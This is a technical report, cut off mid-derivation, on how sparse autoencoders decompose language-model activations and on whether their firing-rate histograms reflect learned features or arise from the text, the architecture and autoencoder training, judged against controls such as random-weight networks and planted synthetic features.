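# Random networks and synthetic data as controls for sparse autoencoder firing rates

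## Sparse autoencoders, firing rates and controls

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that re-expresses the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few parts, chosen from thousands or millions. Researchers use it mainly on language models, hoping that the parts correspond to concepts the model has learned. After training one, they commonly plot a histogram of firing rates, which are how often each part is used. The histogram shows how many of the model's concepts are common and how many are rare only if the parts do correspond to those concepts.

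Some of that histogram might look the same if the language model had learned nothing. To check, researchers run controls that repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, on noise or scrambled text, or on artificial data. Few papers have published firing rates for a trained and a random network side by side, so the evidence is often indirect, and it matters which quantity each experiment measured.

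### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it turns every token into a list of numbers, the activation vector. A layer with 512 neurons yields 512 numbers per token. Most neurons do not stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

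The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is some property of the input, such as "this is Arabic script", and the network represents each one as a direction in the space of activation vectors. Only *n* directions in an *n*-dimensional space can be at right angles to each other, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that exponentially many can be nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are rare, because they are seldom active at the same time.

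Elhage and colleagues showed this on a network with only two dimensions for five features. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far this carries over to real networks, and superposition in large language models remains a widely used hypothesis.

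### The autoencoder

If a few directions out of many make up each activation vector, one can try to recover them. Take an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes a longer vector $\mathbf{f}$, and the decoder rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ from it:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

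ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $f_i$ belongs to one hidden unit, or latent, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the direction which that latent adds to the reconstruction. The $\mathbf{b}$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises, on average over many activation vectors, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent activations, which favors solutions where most latents are zero. Bricken and colleagues hold the columns of $W_d$ at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the columns to match, without setting any latents to zero.

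There are four common ways of enforcing sparsity:

- **L1** is the penalty in the loss above, which charges for the size of the activations as well as their number and so shrinks the ones that stay on.
- **TopK**, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models as large as GPT-4, keeps the *k* largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero.
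- **BatchTopK**, introduced by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, *k* per token on average, so that some tokens use more latents than others.
- **JumpReLU**, introduced by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes anything below it, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

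The choice of activation function affects firing rates. TopK activates the same number of latents on every token, however little there is to describe. A BatchTopK autoencoder that Bussmann and colleagues examined used one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

### A firing-rate histogram by hand

The firing rate of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it is non-zero, which Bricken and colleagues call "feature density". L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and width is the number of latents in the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same 512-neuron layer, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

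A dead latent never fires, or fires less often than a threshold that differs between papers. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. By that standard, up to 90% of their latents died without countermeasures, while 7% died in their largest autoencoder with countermeasures. Bricken and colleagues checked 100 million examples and found that 168 of 4,096 latents never fired. A latent that fires once in 50 million tokens would usually count as dead on the first test and alive on the second.

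A made-up example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose an autoencoder of width five runs over a ten-token text, and a 1 marks each token on which a latent fires:

| Latent | the | cat | sat | on | the | mat | and | the | dog | barked | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
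| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are 13 ones over ten tokens, so L0 is 1.3, which is also the sum of the five firing rates. TopK could not have produced this grid, because every column would need the same number of ones. Each bar of the histogram covers a doubling of the firing rate, so the bars are equally wide on a logarithmic axis. The bar from 0.1 to 0.2 holds latent D, the bar from 0.2 to 0.4 holds A and B, and the bar from 0.4 to 0.8 holds C. Latent E is dead, and zero has no logarithm, so we must either leave E out of the plot or give it an arbitrary tiny value. Real histograms are built the same way, but with thousands of latents and an axis that covers several powers of ten.

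The histogram shows only how often latents fire, not what they respond to. Latents A and B are in the same bar, although A fires on one vocabulary item and B fires on nouns.

### Data or model?

Latent A has a firing rate of 0.3 because three of the ten tokens are "the". Any network, trained or untrained, could support such a latent if it gives "the" a recognisable activation vector. Bricken and colleagues note that a model's activations reflect both the distribution of the data and the way the model transforms it. An autoencoder fitted to those activations mixes the two, so an interesting pattern in the latents may come from either. They add that the patterns could, in principle, be mere correlations in the text, projected into a different space.

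Bricken and colleagues had a partial answer. The autoencoder is fitted only to activations and has no access to what the model does with them afterwards. If switching a latent off changes the model's predictions in a way that fits the latent's apparent meaning, that effect must come from the model. This argument does not apply to firing rates, which are computed from the activations alone. Bricken and colleagues still used the histogram as a guide to how well an autoencoder was working, looking at how many latents it had recovered and how rare the rarest were. They also said there was much about the distribution that they did not understand.

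A histogram's shape has at least four possible sources:

1. **The text.** Some words and topics are common and most are rare, before any network reads them.
2. **The architecture.** Even with random weights, a transformer (the standard design for language models) maps tokens to vectors and mixes information between positions in a particular way.
3. **The learned weights.** This is the source that people usually want to know about.
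4. **The autoencoder's own training.** Its sparsity rule, its width and the accidents of optimisation all affect which latents survive and how often they fire. Bricken and colleagues put one whole group of extremely rare latents down to this source.

### What a control does

A control repeats the same analysis after removing the property of interest, or in a setting where the experimenter knows the right answer. The precedent in interpretability is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The researchers replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones and drew the maps again. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed, although the simple gradient of the output with respect to the image did. The researchers compared the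 failing methods to edge detectors, which trace outlines in an image without using a model. Edge detector output can look convincing because outlines tend to coincide with the object in the picture.

Comparing with a random network can expose problems that a comparison with chance misses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a brain scan of a dead fish showed apparent responses to photographs of people. A standard statistical correction removes that error. The harder cases in AI are effects that are large enough to pass a significance test against chance but no larger than in a randomised network. Bricken and colleagues tried the random-weights comparison on autoencoders for their one-layer model, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later extended it to a range of model sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish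 Trained and Random Transformers*.

Random weights take away only one of the four sources, and other controls take away others:

| Control | Text | Architecture | Learned weights | Autoencoder training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | kept | kept | removed | kept |
| Noise inputs to a trained network | removed | kept | kept | kept |
| Scrambled text | token counts kept, order removed | kept | kept | kept |
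| Frozen random autoencoder | kept | kept | kept | partly fixed at random values |
| Planted features | replaced by chosen probabilities | removed | removed | kept |

In the entries, "random weights" covers several procedures. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the values within each weight matrix, which changed only their arrangement. Heap and colleagues drew new weights with the mean and variance of each trained matrix, and separately used the model's state before training. In one version they kept the trained embeddings (the lookup table that gives each token its first vector), so that control retains some learning.

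For noise inputs, Heap and colleagues replaced the token embeddings in a trained model with random vectors, drawing a new one each time a word appeared. This removes the text, but it also gives the network inputs unlike its training data, so the learned weights probably don't function as they do on text. Scrambling the order of the tokens changes the input less, because each word keeps its frequency and loses only its context.

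The three frozen autoencoders come from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). The first has its decoder fixed at random directions. The second has a decoder that can move only a little from its random start. The third has fixed encoder weights and learns only its thresholds and decoder. The third is the most relevant to firing rates because the encoder determines when a latent fires.

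Planted features dispense with the language model altogether. The experimenter makes each activation vector by adding up known directions,

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i b_i\, c_i\, \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad b_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a ground-truth feature, $c_i$ its strength, and $b_i$ a switch that is on with probability $p_i$. In one of their settings Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, each with $p_i = 0.00625$, which gives 20 active features per sample on average. The true firing-rate histogram is then a single spike, and any spread in the autoencoder's histogram is the autoencoder's doing. No such check exists for a real language model, because, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, stress, nobody knows its true features. The weakness is that the planted data may not resemble real activations.

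### What it means to survive a control

Suppose a histogram has some property *H*, say a long tail of rare latents, and the question is whether the network has learned anything. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{learned}\mid H)}{P(\text{not learned}\mid H)} = \frac{P(H\mid \text{learned})}{P(H\mid \text{not learned})}\times\frac{P(\text{learned})}{P(\text{not learned})}$$

If *H* appears as often in random networks as in trained ones, the first fraction on the right is 1, and seeing *H* does not change the odds. In this sense, a property that appears just as often in a control is uninformative about learning.

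A firing rate may be accurate and useful even if a random network produces a similar one. Latent A does fire on three tokens in ten, and an engineer can use a count of dead latents to see how much of the autoencoder is unused, whatever network it was trained on. Adebayo and colleagues similarly allow that a saliency map that doesn't depend on the learned weights can still carry information about the architecture. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network performs a simple computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and that an autoencoder might describe that computation faithfully.

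A trained and a random network could share a histogram even if their latents had little in common. In the example above, replacing latent A with a second noun latent would leave the histogram unchanged. So even a histogram that survives the control may have arisen differently in the two networks, which is a reason to look at what the latents respond to as well as how often they fire.

Some properties disappear when the model is randomised, and a control is most useful in these cases. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two sets of autoencoders that EleutherAI trained with the same recipe and data, one on the small language model SmolLM2-135M and the other on a randomly initialised copy. It measures a geometric ratio with a floor at about 1. The ratio rose above the floor in all ten layers compared for the trained model but stayed between 1.004 and 1.007 for the random copy, so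 fitting an autoencoder does not by itself produce the excess. However, the ratio is not a firing rate, and the result rests on a single pair of models.

A control's result can also depend on the inputs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reran the random-weights test on purpose-built image tasks, where the correct region to highlight was clearer, and Guided Backpropagation passed. For firing rates, the safest comparison therefore uses the same text, width and sparsity setting for the trained and random networks, and even then the result applies only to that text.

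## Firing-rate histograms of trained language models

Researchers have published firing-rate histograms for language models ranging from one-layer models to models with 27 billion parameters, and five properties recur. Some histograms have a separate cluster of latents that almost never fire. Most have one broad hump, with a tail of rarely firing latents on the left and a few latents that fire very often on the right. As the autoencoder gets wider, the hump moves towards lower rates. Few of the plots come with an experiment that tests what causes these properties.

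### A separate ultralow cluster

Bricken and colleagues saw two groups of latents in many of the histograms for their one-layer model. In a run called A/16, one group peaked near a firing rate of $10^{-7}$, or one token in ten million, and the other near $10^{-5}$. They suspected that the peak at the higher rate combined two, near $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. Almost all the latents in the higher-rate group seemed interpretable and almost none in the lower-rate group did, though they call this evidence anecdotal. The two groups were often perfectly separate in small early experiments. In wide autoencoders with a strong sparsity penalty, the groups often overlapped, and Bricken and colleagues had to use other statistics, such as each latent's bias, to tell them apart.

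They concluded that the lower group, which they named the ultralow density cluster, appeared to be an artifact of the autoencoder's training. One reason to believe this is that longer training made more of these latents stop firing entirely. Their training set-up also suggests how the group could persist. They trained for a million steps on batches of 8,192 activation vectors, and a latent learns only from the vectors on which it fires. A latent with a firing rate of $10^{-7}$ fires about once in 1,200 steps. At four points early in training, they also reset any latent that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors. A latent at $10^{-7}$ would fire about ten times in that period, so it would not be reset. The cluster may therefore partly consist of latents that fire too rarely to learn much but often enough to avoid being reset.

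Neel Nanda replicated the work on a different one-layer model, and Bricken and colleagues published Nanda's summary with their paper. Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000 and formed a distinct cluster. That cutoff is a thousand times higher than the lower peak in A/16, so the two clusters may be different phenomena.

Nearly all the latents in Nanda's cluster had nearly the same encoder direction. 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the cluster's average, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. On one input, 95% of them fired together. Their decoder directions were scattered, but firing depends only on the encoder, so more than half of the entries in this histogram were repeated counts of a single encoder direction.

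Nanda then trained another autoencoder on the same model from a different random start, and its cluster shared almost the same direction (similarity 0.96). Nanda read this as a sign that the direction was "a true thing about the model", though attempts to interpret it failed. The repetition rules out an accident of the random start, but it can't show that the model learned the direction, because both autoencoders were fitted to the same network's activations, which also reflect the text and the architecture.

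A reader of Nanda's longer write-up suggested that the rare latents are dying and haven't finished yet. Suppose a latent is useless for reconstruction. The sparsity penalty then pushes its encoder direction $\mathbf{w}$ and bias $b$ to make

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)\big]$$

as small as possible. In geometric terms, the latent moves towards a flat boundary that has nearly all the activation vectors on its silent side. The best boundary depends on the cloud of activation vectors and hardly at all on where the autoencoder started, so dying latents would converge on one direction in every run. The few tokens on the other side need have nothing in common, which would explain why Nanda couldn't interpret them. And because a latent gets fewer updates the rarer it becomes, the last stretch before death could take a very long time.

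Another of Nanda's experiments fits this account. When Nanda forced a new autoencoder's weights to stay at right angles to the shared direction, a new ultralow cluster formed around a different direction. That would be odd if the latents existed to represent one particular feature of the model, but dying latents could end up at the next-best boundary.

Two observations fit less well with the idea that these latents are dying. Dying latents should have large negative biases, as the ultralow latents of Bricken and colleagues did, but the same reader checked Nanda's autoencoder and did not find such biases. Their firing rates should also fall steadily, but Nanda saw them drift upwards late in training, from below $10^{-5}$ after about 1.6 billion tokens to nearly $10^{-4}$ by 2 billion. This drift is hard to interpret because Nanda's code was re-initialising latents below $10^{-5}$ every 120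 million tokens. As a cleaner test, the reader proposed exempting some rare latents from re-initialisation and watching what happens to them.

Even if the cluster is an artifact of training, the activations may affect its size. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lu, 2026) compared TopK autoencoders with the same architecture, width and sparsity on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Every language model had at least one autoencoder with no dead latents. For many of the protein and vision models, even the best setting left most latents dead. In the protein model ESM3, the share of dead latents fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. The layers with the most dead latents had certain dimensions with large, nearly constant values on every token.

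Lu counted dead latents, which are not quite the same as ultralow ones, but the comparison shows that one training recipe can waste very different numbers of latents depending on the activations. Even if the cluster does depend on the activations, it would not be evidence of learning, because a random network could also have large constant dimensions.

### One broad hump

Gao and colleagues found only one cluster. The logarithm of the firing rate in their autoencoders was roughly Gaussian, so the histogram looked like a bell curve on its logarithmic axis. In a made-up example where the curve is centred on $10^{-4}$ with a standard deviation of half a power of ten, about two thirds of the latents would have rates between $3\times10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$, and about 95% would have rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. The mean rate would be about twice the median, because the frequent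 latents raise it.

The cluster could be missing because of how Gao and colleagues trained their autoencoders. When a latent had not fired for 10 million tokens, their procedure trained it to predict what the rest of the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. They note that this makes $10^{-7}$ roughly the lowest rate a latent can have, which is where the lower peak of A/16 was. They also used TopK instead of an L1 penalty, and larger models, so comparing the two histograms can't show which change removed the cluster.

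More recent histograms also tend to have one hump. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes a smooth distribution for a TopK autoencoder with 4,096 latents on a text-to-speech model. None of its latents was dead in a test of one million tokens. A latent with a firing rate of $10^{-7}$ has about a 90% chance of not firing in that many tokens, so a sizeable ultralow cluster would have shown up as dead latents.

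The same paper reports an average firing rate of 0.0078 and takes the match with 32/4,096 as confirmation that the sparsity rule works. The match is a reasonable check on the code, but TopK with 32 of 4,096 latents active gives that average on any network, trained or random. Only the spread of firing rates around the average could provide information about the model.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes firing-rate histograms for Google's Gemma 3 models at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and at several depths. Most latents had low firing rates, and the histograms had long tails. These autoencoders use JumpReLU, so neither the single hump nor the long tail depends on TopK.

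A latent's position in the hump can depend on how common the property it responds to is in the text. One latent from Bricken and colleagues responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, so its firing rate can be at most about 0.0016. If the text had contained a tenth as much Arabic, the latent would probably have fired about a tenth as often, with no change in the network. A hump made up of many such latents would largely reflect how common different things are in the text. Gao and colleagues report the bell shape without proposing a cause, and other mixtures of common and rare properties might produce a similar shape.

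### The tail of rare latents

Bricken and colleagues hypothesised that a language model contains many features that occur at a wide range of frequencies, and that an autoencoder is less likely to learn the rare ones because they seldom appear in its training data. On this view, a longer tail of rare latents means the autoencoder has captured more of the model's features, which is why the researchers tracked their rarest latents.

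How much of the tail appears in a plot depends on how many tokens the researchers counted. He, Shu and colleagues (*Llama Scope*, 2024) trained 256 autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and called a latent inactive if it did not fire in 100,000 tokens. They considered it satisfactory for about 10% of latents to be inactive, and said that the inactive latents included both very rare latents and training failures. If firings are independent, a latent with a true rate of $10^{-5}$ has a more than one in three chance of not firing in that many tokens. By this test, many of the interpretable latents in A/16 would have counted as inactive.

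| Source | Tokens counted | Expected firings at a rate of $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, inactivity test | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, dead-latent test | 1 million | 0.1 |
| Gao and colleagues, histogram | 15 million | 1.5 |
| McDougall and colleagues, histogram | 51 million | 5 |

Chance can move a latent with only one or two expected firings to a different bar or off the plot, so the far left of a histogram is its least reliable part. A comparison between a trained and a random network needs equal token counts. Otherwise, the network with more tokens may appear to have the longer left tail.

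Latents that fire rarely can still be meaningful. McDougall and colleagues scored latents from Gemma 3 1B by asking a language model to explain each one and then use the explanation to predict which passages would make it fire. Rarer latents scored slightly better, the opposite of what Bricken and colleagues saw in the ultralow cluster, so a low firing rate alone does not show that a latent has failed. But even a rare latent that is easy to explain may not reflect something the network learned, because a sparse autoencoder could find a latent for one uncommon word in an untrained network.

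### Very frequent latents

At the other end of the histogram, a few latents fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Gao et al. examined the most frequent latents in several autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and repeatedly found the same two. One was active on about 40% of tokens and fired more strongly as a text went on, while the other was active on about 35% and fired more strongly near the beginning. He et al. expected frequent latents to be hard to interpret, so they tried to keep the share of latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens below 2%.

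These latents could be a failure of the sparsity rule, or they could represent something present on many tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They trained a TopK autoencoder on activations from a billion tokens and picked out the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They then removed the part of every activation vector that lay in the subspace spanned by these latents' directions, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of less frequent latents. They ran the procedure at widths of 16,384 and 32,768 and measured firing rates over 100 million tokens.

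After Sun and colleagues deleted the frequent latents' subspace, the new autoencoders learned "virtually no" frequent latents at either width. Deleting the comparison subspace instead left many more. The paper shows full distributions but does not give counts in the text. The number of frequent latents levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training did not get rid of them.

The histogram of the first autoencoder could not show whether the frequent latents came from the training recipe or from the activations, because it would look the same in either case. In the experiment, the recipe stayed the same while the activations changed. If the recipe produced frequent latents on any data, they should have appeared again.

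The comparison is imperfect. Many frequent latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so an equal number of ordinary latents probably spans more dimensions. The frequent latents' subspace may also hold more of the variation in the activations, so deleting it may have changed the autoencoder's task more. A comparison subspace with the same dimension and variance would be a stricter test.

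Pairs of opposite latents also affect how to read the high-frequency end of the histogram. A latent can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that takes both signs, such as being early or late in a text. If the quantity is positive about as often as it is negative, each latent can fire on up to half of the tokens. Two frequent latents may therefore represent one direction. Sun and colleagues found that most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a close opposite. Gao and colleagues had also noticed opposite pairs, but interpreted them as an optimisation failure in which the less frequent latent cancels unwanted activity in the other.

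McDougall and colleagues changed the autoencoder's training rather than the activations, adding a penalty on frequent latents. A strong version of the penalty removed every latent with a firing rate above 10%. This doesn't contradict the deletion experiment, because frequent latents seem to need both a suitable subspace in the activations and a training method that allows them. With the penalty, the autoencoder has to spread the same information over rarer latents or leave it in the reconstruction error. A histogram without frequent latents therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks frequent features.

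Sun and colleagues also studied what the frequent latents do, using Google's earlier Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Some separate content words, such as nouns and verbs, from function words. In the last layer, 21 frequent latents raise or lower the probability of words that begin with a particular letter. These are 20% of the frequent latents there, which implies that about 100 of the layer's roughly 16,000 latents are frequent. Another group affects how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. Removing one such direction changed this spread far more than removing randomly chosen directions.

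They explained fewer than half of the frequent latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Some of the explained latents are better evidence of learning than others. An untrained transformer could contain some information about position, since attention (the mechanism that mixes information between tokens) has more earlier tokens to average over as the text goes on. It could also contain some information about word class, because each word has its own vector. The effects on letters and on certainty are better evidence of learning, because they concern the model's output. The deletion experiment shows that frequent latents come from the activations, but because it used only a trained model, it does not show whether training put that subspace there.

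### Lower rates in wider autoencoders

He and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 32,000 and 131,000 latents, both with a sparsity target of 50 active latents per token. They report that the wider ones had lower firing rates, which they expected because the same 50 activations are shared among four times as many latents. Their plot is labeled only for the narrower ones, so the size of the shift is hard to judge. Gao and colleagues also found that the histogram's peak moved to lower rates as width grew at a fixed *k*.

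Bricken and colleagues interpreted the same trend differently. Their wider autoencoders found more latents, including rarer ones, which suggested to them that they had not yet found all the features of their one-layer model. Sharing a fixed number of activations does not fully explain their result, because they compared runs with the same L1 penalty, which does not hold L0 exactly constant. But a wider autoencoder could also produce rarer latents by dividing a common property into narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics, and were unsure whether the model itself makes all these distinctions.

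He and colleagues found a latent for Brexit in a wide autoencoder, while the closest match in the narrower ones was a general latent for historical movements. This shows that extra width can produce a new and sensible rare latent, but not how much of the shift comes from such latents. The shift alone can't settle that, because both explanations predict movement in the same direction.

Google researchers compared autoencoders with widths from about 16,000 to 524,000 on a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. As width increased, most of the histogram shifted towards lower firing rates, but a cluster of extremely frequent latents remained. This would be expected if those latents represent a few directions that are active on many tokens, because dividing these directions further would do little to improve the autoencoder.

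### Causes still in dispute

The ultralow cluster, the bell shape of the hump and the length of the tail have no agreed cause. Researchers mainly disagree about whether the latents in the cluster are dying or represent something real in the activations. Nobody has yet separated the effects of the text, the network and the autoencoder on the hump and the tail. The shift with width has an accepted explanation when L0 is fixed, but it is unknown how many of the new rare latents correspond to learned features. Frequent latents depend on a subspace of the activations, and only a comparison with an untrained network can show whether that subspace is learned.

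## What arithmetic and token counts predict without any learning

Before comparing a trained network with a random one, it helps to know how much of a firing-rate histogram follows from the sparsity setting, the text and the number of tokens counted. This report derives the calculations for latents below from simple assumptions, so their results are predictions, not measurements. The word-count statistics and power-law tests come from published work.

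### The mean rate is L0 divided by width

Let $a_{it}$ be 1 if latent $i$ fires on token $t$, and 0 otherwise. With $M$ latents and $N$ tokens, the mean firing rate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} a_{it}\Big)=\frac{1}{M}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{i} a_{it}\Big)=\frac{L_0}{M}$$

because the order of the two sums does not matter. This holds for any network and any text. A TopK autoencoder with $k=64$ and 16,384 latents has a mean rate of 64/16,384, or 0.39%. With $k=32$ and 262,144 latents, the mean is 0.012%, which is 32 times lower.

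If $k$ stays fixed, doubling the width halves the mean firing rate. The two widths that He and colleagues trained differ by a factor of four, so the mean must fall by the same factor, a leftward shift of 0.6 on a log10 axis, whatever the extra latents respond to.

The L0 in the formula must be measured on the text in question, because it can differ from the nominal $k$. After training, He and colleagues replaced their TopK rule with a fixed threshold that lets an average of 50 latents fire per token. On documents much longer than those in training, L0 rose to 55. The mean firing rate therefore rose by a tenth, although neither the network nor the autoencoder had changed.

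The formula counts dead latents in the width, so it understates the mean rate of the live ones. If half the latents are dead, the live ones' mean rate is twice what the formula gives, and if 90% are dead, it is ten times as high. Autoencoders for a trained and a random network could therefore have humps in different places, even with the same $k$ and width, just because more latents died in one of them.

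The formula determines the mean firing rate but not where the distribution of rates peaks. Suppose the rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic axis, with a standard deviation of $s$ powers of ten. The peak is then at the median, and the mean is $10^{1.15s^2}$ times the median. For the autoencoder with a mean of 0.39%, the median would be about 0.2% if $s$ is 0.5, but only 0.028% if $s$ is 1. A few frequent latents can also raise the mean above the median. If 100 latents fire on 20% of tokens each, they use an average of 20 of the 64 activations per token, leaving 44 for the other 16,284 latents.

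Some latents must also fire often when $k$ is large relative to the autoencoder's width. Gao and colleagues found many very frequent latents in autoencoders on GPT-2 small when $k$ was 512. At a width of 2,048, the mean rate is 25%, so some latents had to fire on at least a quarter of tokens. At a width of 32,768, the same $k$ gives a mean of 1.6%, so any frequent latents would need another explanation. Gao and colleagues suggest that when $k$ is close to the number of dimensions (768 here), an autoencoder can do well by learning the $k$ directions with the most variation and using them on most tokens.

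### One latent for each vocabulary item

Zipf's law says that the second most common word in a text appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. More generally, the word of rank $r$ has frequency $p_r = C r^{-a}$, with $a$ close to 1. Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for each vocabulary item, and each latent fires whenever its item appears. This is a useful baseline because autoencoders trained on random-weight transformers often learn single-token latents.

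The firing rates are then simply the token frequencies. The number of latents with a rate of at least $p$ is $r(p)=(C/p)^{1/a}$, and the number per unit of logarithmic rate, which sets the height of the histogram, is

$$\left|\frac{dr}{d\ln p}\right|=\frac{1}{a}\left(\frac{C}{p}\right)^{1/a}\propto p^{-1/a}$$

If $a=1$, each bar is ten times as tall as the bar one power of ten to its right. The histogram rises to the left until it reaches the frequency of the rarest vocabulary item, then drops abruptly to zero.

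The second column of this table shows the ramp for a made-up vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with $a=1$, where the most common token makes up 8.8% of the text:

| Firing rate | One latent per token | After splitting and merging |
|---|---|---|
| Above $10^{-2}$ | 8 | 0 |
| $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | 79 | 0 |
| $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | 790 | about 3,000 |
| $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 7,897 | about 12,000 |
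| $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 41,226 | 0 |
| Below $10^{-6}$ | 0 | 0 |

The cliff is at a rate of $1.8\times10^{-6}$, and half the vocabulary lies within a factor of two of it.

The third column shows what happens if latents don't match tokens one to one. An autoencoder may split a common token among several latents, each for a different context. The 87 tokens with rates above $10^{-3}$ make up 44% of this text, so splitting them into latents that each fire at a rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ would give about 2,200 latents. An autoencoder may also merge several rare tokens into one latent. Merging the 41,226 rarest tokens in groups of ten would give about 4,100 latents, all with rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$.

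Splitting removes latents from the right of the histogram and merging removes them from the left, so together they narrow the ramp. The cliff remains in this example because every group has ten tokens. If group sizes varied, the cliff would become a slope and the histogram would look more like a hump. An autoencoder with fewer latents than vocabulary items must merge or ignore some tokens. If it ignored the rarest, the ramp would keep its shape but stop at a higher firing rate.

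A single latent per token can't account for a whole firing-rate histogram at typical sparsity settings. Exactly one latent would fire at each position, so L0 would be 1. In an autoencoder with $k=64$, these latents would supply only 1/64 of the firings. Even in a random network, the rest must come from additional latents for the same tokens or from latents that respond to many tokens.

Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2019), in *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law*, give the conversion from ranks to counts that the ramp depends on. If the rank exponent is $a$, the number of words that appear exactly $n$ times falls as $n^{-(1+1/a)}$. On a logarithmic axis, each bar covers a range of counts proportional to $n$, so the number of words per bar falls as $n^{-1/a}$, as above. They stress that the conversion is exact only for large counts. By their formula with $a=1$, the pure power law overstates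 the number of words seen ten times by 10% and the number seen once by a factor of two.

Real text also departs from the simple law. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws are Determined by the Expansion into the Adjacent Possible* describes a second, steeper slope for rare words, with a rank exponent above two. At $a=2$, each bar is only about three times as tall as the bar one power of ten to its right, so the ramp still rises, but more gently. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* fitted three versions of the law to 31,075 texts from Project Gutenberg, an online library. All three have the same limiting slope for frequent words, so the choice between them matters mostly for rare words. Token counts also differ from word counts, because language models usually break rare words into more common pieces. Counting a particular model's tokens is therefore a safer way to predict its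 ramp than assuming an exponent.

### Latents that respond to noise

A broad hump can also arise without words or features. Suppose the activation vectors are Gaussian noise with mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A latent with encoder direction $\mathbf{w}$ and total bias $b$ fires when $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution, so the firing rate is

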